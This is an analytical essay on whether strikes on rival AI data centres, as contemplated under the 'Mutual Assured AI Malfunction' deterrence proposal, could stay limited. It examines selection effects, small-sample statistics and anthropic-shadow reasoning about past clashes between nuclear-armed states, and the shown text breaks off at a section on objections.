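# Selection effects in the record of limited clashes between nuclear-armed states, and what they mean for strikes on AI facilities

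## The argument that a strike on AI facilities could stay limited

Some of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another along the Ussuri River in 1969. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999 and traded air and missile strikes in May 2025. These were limited clashes, meaning uses of force between two nuclear-armed states that ended without nuclear use or full-scale war. They are much of the evidence about how far one nuclear-armed state can go against another before the fighting escalates into a larger conventional war or nuclear use.

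Since 2025, some security writers have discussed attacking a rival's AI facilities to keep the rival from gaining a decisive lead. These facilities are mostly data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it matters a great deal whether a bounded strike is possible, meaning an attack that aims to disable a chosen target and go no further. Past clashes between nuclear-armed states seem to suggest that it is, but the strength of that evidence depends on how those clashes came to be included in the record.

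### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published the best-known proposal, "Superintelligence Strategy", with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if only one state had artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, that state might develop weapons that could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It argues that rivals would therefore sabotage the project, or threaten to, and that this prospect would discourage any state from openly seeking dominance. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

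MAIM includes an escalation ladder that starts with spying on the rival project and covertly sabotaging it, then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres and, above those, physical attacks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the upper rungs as strikes on the computing hardware and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to communicate the ladder clearly in advance, place data centres far from cities and give one another some view into them. These measures would help keep an attack small. A government that knows the ladder is more likely to recognise when an attack is on a low rung, and a missile strike on a data centre far from a city would kill fewer people.

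Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the critics that September. They argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have lax security. They tie the threat of sabotage to a trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis, one of the critics, had objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before any rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

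Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warned that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger but mostly attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which would create it with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They argue that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least make attacks more orderly than if states improvised them. That comparative claim may well be right, but the risk of nuclear war from any given strike could still be high, and Hendrycks and Khoja give no figure for it.

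Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAD relies on dependable retaliation against a known attacker, and that MAIM would lack both. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage sets a project back whether or not the victim learns who did it. That is a fair point about a corrupted training run, but a missile strike is much harder to disown. Once the victim knows who fired, the outcome depends on how the victim responds.

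### What the CNAS report recommends

Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper stipulates a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would compete in it. Its nine recommendations include opening diplomatic channels with Beijing and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None calls for an attack. The closest is that Washington should hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might step in to keep China from reaching AGI, and the participants could easily decide that no strike is worth the risk. Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical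 dominance, which weakens the main motive for striking.

The press coverage was more dramatic. Drawing on the South China Morning Post, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Stokes wanted readiness drills for measures up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres. It also quotes him as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That prediction about the victim's restraint bears directly on whether an attack could stay limited, but it is hedged and concerns cyberattacks rather than bombing.

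Interest in the idea extends beyond these two proposals. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the US–China race as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. In AI Futures' *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues describe a future they would welcome, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Physical attacks on data centres have already happened. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities on 1 March 2026.

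### The inference, premise by premise

A threat to bomb data centres deters a rival only if the rival believes it. If the bombing would probably bring on a nuclear war, which would ruin the attacker too, belief is hard to come by. Anyone who wants to put physical strikes on the ladder therefore needs some reason to think that the fighting could stop there, and the history of limited clashes is the obvious place to look for one. Spelled out, the argument from that history runs as follows:

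1. Nuclear-armed states have used force against each other.
2. Those clashes stopped short of nuclear use and full-scale war.
3. So there is a level of force below which one nuclear-armed state can safely strike another.
4. A state could keep a bounded strike on AI facilities below that level, and so could carry one out without starting a nuclear war.

Few people state this argument openly. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest, but they cite no limited clash between nuclear-armed states. They point instead to MAD's success in helping to prevent nuclear war, and to the US power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though Washington has never said exactly what would provoke a response. They also liken MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

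None of these examples shows that a strike on a nuclear-armed rival would stay limited. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. MAD and the power grid involve attacks that never happened, so they offer evidence about deterrence but little about what follows when it fails. The grid example may even suggest that a strike would not stay limited. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. If Washington came to regard its largest data centres as critical infrastructure, attacking them would carry the same risk of nuclear retaliation.

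More often, writers take the third step for granted. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states facing a determined rival should apply "escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort". This works only if the rival reads an attack as a message and replies in proportion. It might, but that is an empirical claim about how governments behave under attack, and it needs evidence. The numbered argument is thus a reconstruction. A defender of MAIM could reject it and say only that strikes will happen whether or not anyone wants them, but would still need another reason to expect the strikes to stay small.

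The first two premises are close to historical fact, but the third and fourth are more doubtful. The third assumes that the danger point lies at a fixed level of force. If every clash instead carries some chance of going badly wrong, through an accident, a misread radar screen or a commander who exceeds orders, then no level of force is safe, though some are safer than others. A run of good outcomes would then show only that the chance was not very high. The fourth premise applies a lesson learned mostly from fights over borders and disputed territory to an attack on something the victim may regard as the basis of its future power.

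### Returning aircraft and missing clashes

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald worked on how to estimate the vulnerability of bombers from the damage on those that returned. Planes hit in the most vulnerable places were less likely to return, so it would have been a mistake to put armour where the returning planes had the most holes. In a hypothetical example, enemy fire hits 100 bombers in the fuselage and another 100 in the engine, and 95 of the first group return but only 40 of the second. An inspector on the airfield counts 95 damaged fuselages and 40 damaged engines and decides that the fuselage needs the armour, even though engine hits brought down 60 planes and fuselage hits only five.

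This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when whatever determines which cases we observe also affects their outcomes. A hit to the engine brings the plane down and so keeps it out of the inspector's sample. An inspector who overlooks this falls into survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed through a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it.

The record of limited clashes has a worse gap than Wald's data had. Wald knew that planes were missing, but there are no clashes that ended in nuclear use to compare with the rest. A list of limited clashes would contain no nuclear wars however dangerous clashes were, because a clash that went nuclear would not qualify for the list. It is more informative that no armed clash between nuclear-armed states has gone nuclear at all, but this is consistent with either a low risk or a moderate risk combined with luck.

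The record also leaves out attacks that leaders considered but did not carry out. Leaders choose which attacks to launch, and if they call off the most dangerous ones, the clashes that did occur will have stayed limited more often than the cancelled attacks would have. The political scientist James Fearon examined this selection problem in his work on deterrence.

And the record is short. What a short record can do is easiest to see in terms of a prior and a posterior, which are how likely each possible level of risk seems before and after one counts the evidence. Take an analyst who thinks it equally likely that a clash carries a 1% or a 10% chance of nuclear use. Ten clashes then pass without any. If the true risk is 1%, the probability of such a run is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90%. If it is 10%, the probability is about 35%. Bayes' rule says to weight each prior by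 the probability of the evidence and rescale so that the two add up to one:

posterior for 1% = (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.35) ≈ 0.72

The analyst's confidence in the lower risk rises substantially, from 50% to 72%, but that still leaves a 28% chance that each clash is ten times as dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the ten clashes were a fair sample, and the scrubbed missions cast doubt on that.

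Any rate taken from past cases also depends on the reference class, which is the set of cases counted. For an American strike on a Chinese data centre, the class might be all limited clashes, or only those in which one side hit the other's undisputed home territory. It might also be attacks on weapons programmes, as the comparison with Iran implies, though most of the states attacked in those cases did not have nuclear weapons. These classes differ in size and history, and statistics alone are not enough to choose between them.

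### Three different questions about risk

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions about escalation to nuclear use as one, though they have different answers. The first is how often the clashes that states fought escalated. The second is how often the strikes that leaders considered would have escalated if all of them had been carried out. The third is how likely a new kind of strike is to escalate.

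The risk of nuclear use in the clashes that states fought can differ greatly from the risk across all the strikes their leaders considered. Suppose leaders consider 20 strikes. They carry out the ten that look safest, each with a 1% risk of nuclear use, and drop the other ten, each with a 20% risk. The average risk is 1% among the strikes carried out and 10.5% among all 20. A historian who could study only the strikes carried out would probably find no nuclear use and no evidence of the higher average. Selection could also have the opposite effect. If leaders fight mainly when the stakes are high enough for them to accept great danger, the clashes they fought were riskier than the strikes they passed over.

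The first question is enough only if leaders would choose a strike on AI facilities as carefully as they chose past strikes. A president who orders a strike because earlier clashes stayed limited has relaxed the caution that may have limited them, and could launch the kind of attack that earlier leaders called off.

A government considering a strike on AI facilities would be considering a new kind of strike, and the response can't be predicted directly from past rates. Even a perfect count of the strikes that were carried out and those that weren't would leave open whether Beijing or Washington would treat the loss of its main AI project like the loss of a border post or more like an attack on its nuclear forces.

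## How many clashes there have been, and what a record without nuclear use can show

Estimating how often fighting between nuclear-armed states leads to nuclear use requires a count of the fights. Morris, in a monograph for the US Army's Command and General Staff College, finds only two direct conflicts between nuclear powers, the Soviet–Chinese fighting of 1969 and the Kargil War of 1999. Some lists of crises have more than fifty entries, and the loosest criteria for inclusion give more than a hundred. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of these cases, so estimates of the risk depend heavily on how many cases are counted and how much they have in common.

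### The clashes

Six episodes fit the definition of a limited clash without much argument, and two more are disputed.

| Pair and place | Year | Highest level of force | Rough deaths | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union–China, Ussuri River | 1969 | Infantry, artillery and tanks | Disputed, perhaps 100 to over 1,000 | Talks between the two premiers |
| India–Pakistan, Kargil | 1999 | Infantry, artillery and air strikes | Over 1,000 | Pakistan withdrew under US pressure |
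| India–Pakistan | 2016 | Indian ground raids in Pakistani-held Kashmir | Few confirmed | Pakistan denied that the raids took place |
| India–Pakistan | 2019 | Air strikes and air combat | Perhaps 10 to 20 confirmed | Pakistan returned a captured pilot |
| India–China, Galwan Valley | 2020 | Hand-to-hand fighting | At least 24 | Talks and a gradual pull-back |
| India–Pakistan | 2025 | Missiles, drones, aircraft and artillery | About 70 | Ceasefire after four days |
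| *Disputed:* United States–Soviet Union, Korea | 1950–53 | Jet combat | Well over 100 Soviet airmen, plus US crews | Korean armistice |
| *Disputed:* Israel–Soviet Union, over Egypt | 1970 | Jet combat | A handful of Soviet pilots | Ceasefire between Israel and Egypt |

Many of the death tolls are uncertain. The Ussuri fighting began when Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island, and skirmishes continued for six months. ThePrint reports that the Correlates of War Project, a standard academic catalogue, does not class the fighting as a war. But *Nuclear Deterrence* (Wieninger, 2004), a doctoral thesis on crises between nuclear powers, cites incomplete evidence that more than 1,000 people may have died, which would meet the catalogue's definition of a war.

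Kargil does meet it. Indian aircraft attacked Pakistani-backed forces that had crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, and at least 38,000 people on the Pakistani side fled their homes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Until then, believers in nuclear deterrence could say that two nuclear powers had never fought a war. Wieninger observes that they afterwards claimed instead that nuclear powers would fight only limited wars. By the dictionary definition, though, every war between India and Pakistan had been limited, including those fought before either had the bomb.

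Most of the later fighting has also been between India and Pakistan. ORF America reports that India answered terrorist attacks with ground assaults in 2016, air strikes on a training camp in 2019 and missile strikes on nine targets on 7 May 2025. Some of the 2025 targets were in Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army and economy. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, the exchange grew as Pakistan shot down Indian jets and sent drones against bases in 15 places, India attacked Pakistani radars, and Pakistan launched missiles and drones at 36 locations on 8 May. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) puts the death toll at around 70 and adds that neither side had previously fired missiles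 deep into the other's territory since both became nuclear powers.

Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other with clubs and stones at Galwan, the first deaths on that border since 1975, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). The 1975 deaths came a year after India's first nuclear test, so they arguably belong in the record too, although Wieninger does not count India as a nuclear power until 1987.

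The two disputed entries raise similar problems. Soviet pilots in Korea flew under Chinese or North Korean markings, and both Moscow and Washington kept quiet about it. The combat was direct, but it was part of a much larger war and depended on a pretence that would be hard to repeat after a missile strike on a data centre. In July 1970 Israeli pilots shot down several Soviet fighters over Egypt. Wieninger, following the historian Avner Cohen, counts Israel as nuclear-armed from May 1967, which makes this a clash between nuclear powers. The data set that Wieninger adapted dates Israel's capability to 1973, which would exclude the clash.

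### How the counting rule changes the total

That data set comes from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which identified 434 international crises between 1918 and 2001. The project counts a state as in crisis if its leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a heightened chance of fighting, even if nobody fires a shot. Wieninger found 17 crises with at least one nuclear power on each side. They include the standoffs over Berlin and Cuba, but also the civil war in Angola and the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998.

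Another 89 crises had a nuclear power on only one side, which brings the total to 106. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig's crisis data have 52 entries, partly because he lists pairs of opponents, so one crisis can produce several entries. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists six armed conflicts between states in 2025. Only the one between India and Pakistan had nuclear weapons on both sides, but three more had them on one side, so including one-sided cases raises that year's count from one to four.

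It is also unclear where one clash ends and the next begins. UCDP describes fighting between India and Pakistan that grew steadily more intense from 2013, so the raids of 2016 and the air strikes of 2019 were peaks in a long exchange of fire. A researcher could count two clashes, one conflict or hundreds of shelling incidents. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) describes the same problem with labels such as the Hundred Years' War, which historians use for many separate fights. The paper notes that any long conflict could be cut into 25-year pieces, but that choosing 25 years over 17 would be arbitrary.

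The longest lists are the least useful for judging an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. In the 89 one-sided crises, the opponent could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Crises such as Berlin in 1961 carried some nuclear risk, perhaps a great deal, but they can't show how a government responds after a rival has bombed it. Cases of direct fighting are more useful, but few of them closely resemble such an attack. The fighting at the Ussuri, Kargil and Galwan and the 2016 raids in Kashmir all took place on disputed territory. The only undisputed clashes in which one side struck territory that clearly belonged to the other were those of 2019 and 2025, both between India and Pakistan.

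The clashes also stopped short of full-scale war, but this is weak evidence that nuclear weapons restrained them, because few disputes become wars anyway. Wieninger cites a finding that only 5% of about 2,000 militarised disputes since 1816 became wars of any kind. Among all ICB crises, the share was 13.5%. At that rate, we would expect two or three wars from 17 crises, and there was one, or two if the Ussuri fighting counts. Even if nuclear weapons made no difference, 17 crises would produce no more than one war about 31% of the time.

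Wieninger also studied how leaders made their decisions in each of the 17 crises and found only one, the Cuban missile crisis, in which mutual possession of nuclear weapons clearly led both sides to avoid war. This test is hard to meet because it requires good evidence about two governments, one of them often secretive. Still, many of the crises may have stayed small for local reasons, such as limited aims or a lack of anything worth a larger war.

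### What zero events can rule out

Suppose that every clash carries the same chance *p* of nuclear use, and that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a clash stays non-nuclear is then 1 − p, and the chance that all of *n* clashes do is:

(1 − p)^n

The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest value they cannot rule out, known as the 95% upper limit:

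upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of three, a common shortcut, puts the limit at 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For short lists, it overstates the limit.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess rather than an upper limit. It makes the strong assumption that, before any clashes are observed, every value of p between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After updating on n clashes without nuclear use, the average of the posterior is 1/(n + 2), which is the estimated chance that the next clash goes nuclear.

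| Clashes without nuclear use | 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Laplace's estimate for the next clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 52 | 6% | 6% | 1.9% |

If the risk of nuclear use were 39% per clash, as in the top row, six clashes would still all end without it one time in twenty. That figure is not an estimate of the actual risk. The short record is weak evidence in both directions, since six clashes without nuclear use are less than twice as likely at a risk of 1% as at a risk of 10%.

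An analyst can lower the upper limit from 39% to 6% by choosing a longer list of clashes, without learning anything new about what happens when one nuclear power attacks another. Even 6% would be an enormous chance of nuclear war to accept for one operation. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 clashes without nuclear use. There have been six in the 57 years since the Ussuri fighting, and at that pace the other 293 would take more than 2,700 years. For the two clashes that included strikes on undisputed home territory, the limit is 78% and Laplace's estimate is 25%. The rule of three doesn't work for so few cases, since it gives 150%.

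The estimates from Laplace's rule are also doubtful. With no clashes on record, the rule gives a probability of one half, and hardly anyone in early 1969 could have thought that a border skirmish had an even chance of going nuclear. A prior that favours low risks yields much lower estimates. The 12.5% figure therefore depends more on the rule's prior than on what happened at Kargil or Galwan.

### Four clashes from one rivalry

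All of this arithmetic assumes that the clashes are independent, and they aren't. Four of the six undisputed ones were between India and Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds the crises of 2001–02 and 2008 to the same series. The series grew out of a dispute over Kashmir that the two countries had fought over before they had nuclear weapons. If something about this rivalry keeps its fights small, such as the two countries' long practice at reading each other's moves, it may have limited all four clashes.

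Suppose that half of all rivalries carry no risk of nuclear use, and that in the other half each clash carries a 20% risk. Before any fighting, the estimated risk for a clash in any rivalry is 10%. If one pair of states then fights four times without nuclear use, the chance that the pair is dangerous falls from 50% to 29%, because a dangerous pair would avoid nuclear use in all four clashes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), while a safe pair always would. The pair's estimated risk per clash falls to about 6%. For a pair that has never fought, the estimate remains 10%. On these assumptions, four clashes between India and Pakistan would not change the estimated risk of a clash between the United States and China. In reality the pairs have some things in common, above all the fear of nuclear war, so the clashes do offer some guidance about other pairs, though less than one clash in each of four separate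 rivalries would.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They discount a group of *m* related cases to:

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between the cases, from 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for duplicates. At r = 0.5, the four India–Pakistan clashes count as 1.6 independent cases. Adding the Ussuri and Galwan fighting brings the total to 3.6, and the upper limit on p rises from 39% to about 57%. If the four are duplicates, the total is three and the limit is 63%. The correction is rough because nobody can estimate r from clashes that all ended without nuclear use.

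Longer lists have the same problem. Sixteen of Wieninger's 17 crises grew out of three long conflicts: East-West, Arab-Israeli, and India-Pakistan. The Soviet Union was a party to 12 of them.

The risk may also change from one clash to the next, because leaders learn from the last one. Wieninger finds that American–Soviet crises became rarer and generally less severe after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that the superpowers learned caution. Crises between India and Pakistan, however, became more frequent after the nuclear tests of 1998. India's responses to terrorist attacks have also become more forceful, from no military action in 2008 to ground raids, then air strikes, then missiles. Each safe outcome may have encouraged New Delhi to use more force the next time. If so, the average risk of past clashes would understate the risk of the next one.

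### How risk adds up over several strikes

A state that bombs a rival's data centres may have to do it again, since the rival can buy more chips and rebuild. If each strike carries a risk *p* of nuclear use, the chance that at least one of *k* strikes leads to it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For ten strikes, that chance is 18% if *p* is 2%, and 40% if *p* is 5%.

These figures treat p as known. When it is uncertain, early strikes that pass without nuclear use are evidence that it was low all along. Under Laplace's prior, after n clashes without nuclear use, the chance that the next k also stay non-nuclear is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After six such clashes, a campaign of five strikes would have a 7/12 chance of staying non-nuclear, and so a 42% risk of nuclear use. Applying Laplace's 12.5% to each strike separately would give 49%. Laplace's prior makes both figures pessimistic, but the first is lower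 because it updates the risk after each safe strike.

A campaign could also be more dangerous than either formula implies. A government might tolerate the loss of one data centre but decide after the third that it had to stop the attacks by any means. Or both sides might settle into a pattern, as India and Pakistan did with shelling in Kashmir. The table of clashes gives little evidence about which is more likely, because none of its entries was a sustained bombing campaign by one nuclear power against another.

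### Why the clashes do not reveal a safe limit

Every clash between nuclear-armed states stopped at some level of force without nuclear use, so we learn only that it would have taken more force than that to trigger nuclear use in that case. Statisticians call such observations censored. Similarly, when a medical study ends after five years, the researchers know only that the surviving patients lived for at least that long.

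We can rate the force used in each clash on an invented scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is all-out conventional war. Galwan might be at 5, the 2016 raids at 10, the 2019 air strikes at 15, the Ussuri fighting at 25, Kargil at 35 and the May 2025 fighting at 40. One hypothetical theorist holds that nuclear use follows whenever force passes 45, and a second puts the limit at 95. A third thinks the limit differs from case to case and is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 200, where a limit above 100 means that even all-out conventional war would not trigger nuclear use.

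| Theory | Chance of the six clean outcomes | Nuclear risk of a strike at force 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit always at 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Limit always at 95 | 100% | 0% |
| Limit varies from 0 to 200 | 49% | 25% |

The first two theories fit the six clashes perfectly, so someone who began with equal confidence in each has no reason to favor either now. Yet they make opposite predictions about a strike slightly larger than any before it. If the limit varies, no level of force is safe, and even a raid at force 10 carries a 5% risk. This third theory fits the record less well, but it would still produce six clashes without nuclear use about half the time. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three theories would end with 40% in each of the fixed limits and 20% in the varying one.

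The clashes show that a nuclear-armed state does not always answer a missile strike on its home territory with nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) judges that the fighting of May 2025 crossed earlier thresholds in reach, weapons and impact. SIPRI, as quoted in The Tribune, says that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. This is probably the most useful fact in the record for anyone who thinks a bounded strike is possible, but it is only one case, and both governments wanted to stop.

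SIPRI also says that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Standard statistical methods for censored data assume that whatever ends an observation is unrelated to how close the subject was to failing. In a medical study, this holds well enough if researchers lose touch with patients who have moved house, but not if patients leave because they are dying. The assumption also fails when leaders stop a clash because they sense danger, since the table does not distinguish a clash that ended just short of nuclear use from one that never came close.

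The force used in a clash can't be measured on a single scale. Kargil killed many more people than the fighting of May 2025, but it was fought on remote mountain ridges, while the 2025 strikes reached Pakistan's heartland. It is hard to say which used more force in the sense that matters for nuclear risk. A night strike on an isolated data centre could kill fewer people than died at Galwan, well within the range of deaths in past clashes, yet the victim might stand to lose far more than in any of them.

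### The wars that dominate the total

A count of clashes also treats them all alike, although the harm they do varies enormously. Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 armed conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties, including a few episodes of mass killing by dictatorships. They found an extremely fat tail, meaning the largest wars are rare but still common enough to dominate the total. Above about 25,000 casualties, the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls roughly as that size raised to the power −0.67. A war ten times as large is only about 4.6 times as rare, so wars in each tenfold size range cause roughly twice as many casualties in total as those in the range below.

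Cirillo and Taleb found that the deadliest war's share of total casualties did not shrink towards zero, however many wars they added. The Second World War alone accounts for about 73 million deaths in their data. By contrast, the tallest person's share of total height does shrink towards zero as a sample of people grows.

An average from data like these will usually be too low, because most samples miss the very largest events. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the missing part with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, and capped a war's possible deaths at the world's population. They scaled casualties in past wars to today's population and looked at wars above 145,000. Those wars averaged 17.7 million casualties in the data, and Cirillo and Taleb estimated the true average at 36.9 million. Because historians' figures for old wars are unreliable, they also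 reran the analysis 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed at random. The tail stayed extremely fat in more than 99% of the runs.

They then turned to the "long peace", the absence since 1945 of any war on the scale of the two world wars. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties were on average 93 years apart, and large wars since 1500 occurred at random with no visible trend. If that rate still held, there would be about a 52% chance of sixty years without such a conflict. By the rule of three, it would take about 280 years without one to show at the 95% level that the rate had fallen. Chance is a less likely explanation when wars are scaled to today's population, because the average gap is then only 35 years and the chance of sixty years without such a conflict falls to about 18%.

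Cirillo later put the point more strongly in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), writing that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". That is a slight overstatement, because sixty quiet years would be good evidence against a theory that predicted such a war every 15 years. In their 2015 analysis, Cirillo and Taleb wrote that the data neither support nor refute a lasting change, so the analysis does not show that the world is as dangerous as ever. Someone can still believe that nuclear weapons have made great wars rarer, but needs an argument based on something other than the length of the peace.

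Their numbers do not transfer directly to clashes between nuclear powers, because almost all the wars they studied took place before nuclear weapons existed, and most of the clashes in the table are too small to have entered their data. The lesson about samples still applies. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses the term "hidden tail" for the part of a distribution beyond the largest value yet observed. For clashes between nuclear-armed states, every outcome with nuclear use lies in the hidden tail.

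Suppose that 99 clashes in 100 kill 500 people each, and the hundredth goes nuclear and kills 50 million. The true average is about 500,000 deaths per clash, nearly all of them from the one nuclear case. Someone who studied ten clashes would have about a 90% chance of finding no nuclear use, and in that case would put the average at 500, a thousand times too low.

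## Whether our own survival distorts the record

A more basic, though flawed, objection to estimating risk from a clean record is that survivors may learn nothing from the absence of a war that would have killed everyone. If a clash between nuclear powers had led to such a war, nobody would be here to count clashes, so survivors will never find one in their past, however likely it was. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, a blog post, takes this view of the Cold War and concludes that we can draw "basically zero insight" about the chance of such disasters. If that were right, the upper limits calculated from past clashes would be worthless. The argument comes from research on natural catastrophes such as supervolcanoes, where its flaw is easiest to see.

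### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) sets out the argument with a simple model introduced in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). The paper's term "anthropic shadow" refers to the catastrophes that people cannot find in their own past because those events would have prevented them from existing.

In the model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption has a chance *P* of happening in some stretch of time, and humanity has a chance *Q* of surviving it. People can look back on their past only if there was no eruption, which has a chance of 1 − P, or if there was one and humanity survived, which has a chance of PQ. The chance that those people find an eruption in their past is therefore:

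PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues consider an eruption that has an even chance (P = 0.5) of happening once in a million years and that humanity would have a 10% chance (Q = 0.1) of surviving. The formula gives 1/11, or about 9%, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high as the estimate. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that estimates based on the past are completely unreliable for events humanity could not have survived. They are mainly concerned with natural hazards, and note that the distant past is seldom very informative about man-made ones.

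Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already made a related argument about events that would destroy all life in a region of space, such as vacuum decay. This is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. They warned that life's long survival on Earth gives "a false sense of security", because even if such events typically struck a region every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a place that had escaped.

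To get around this, they used the date of Earth's formation. If such events were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and they calculated from this that such events happen at most about once in a billion years. They add that this limit does not in general apply to man-made disasters such as nuclear annihilation.

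### Thomas's reply

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts the 5.5 figure but argues that it does not show what it seems to show. His reply has three steps:

1. Long survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare.
2. If we take survival as given, the true rate is probably higher than the rate in the historical record.
3. These two effects cancel out, so the historical rate is a good guide after all.

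On his reading, Ćirković and colleagues noticed the effect in step 2 and neglected the one in step 1.

A worked example shows how the two cancel. Suppose that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving any eruption, and that it has lived through 11 periods with one eruption. We want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | What it favours |
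|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row is the anthropic shadow, and it favours the higher rate. But survival is much stronger evidence for the lower rate, and dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Ignoring survival and comparing only how likely one eruption in 11 periods would be at each rate also gives 72 to 1.

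Thomas starts with a coin to explain why the cancellation is exact. Jacob flips it many times to estimate its chance of landing heads, and the share of heads is a good guide. Now suppose Jacob has a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads, but happens to stay silent throughout. The silence is evidence that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

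Thomas then replaces heads with eruptions and barking with extinction, and adds a Martian named Jill, who counts the eruptions from a safe distance. Her position is the same as Jacob's. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same geology and history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That isn't evidence about volcanoes, so if Jill can trust the record, Jack can too.

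The same reasoning makes Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect argument from planet formation unnecessary. Thomas uses the survival of our region of space directly as evidence and finds, with 95% confidence, that vacuum decay happens on average no more than once in 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's method gave a limit of once in 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

### Objections to the reply

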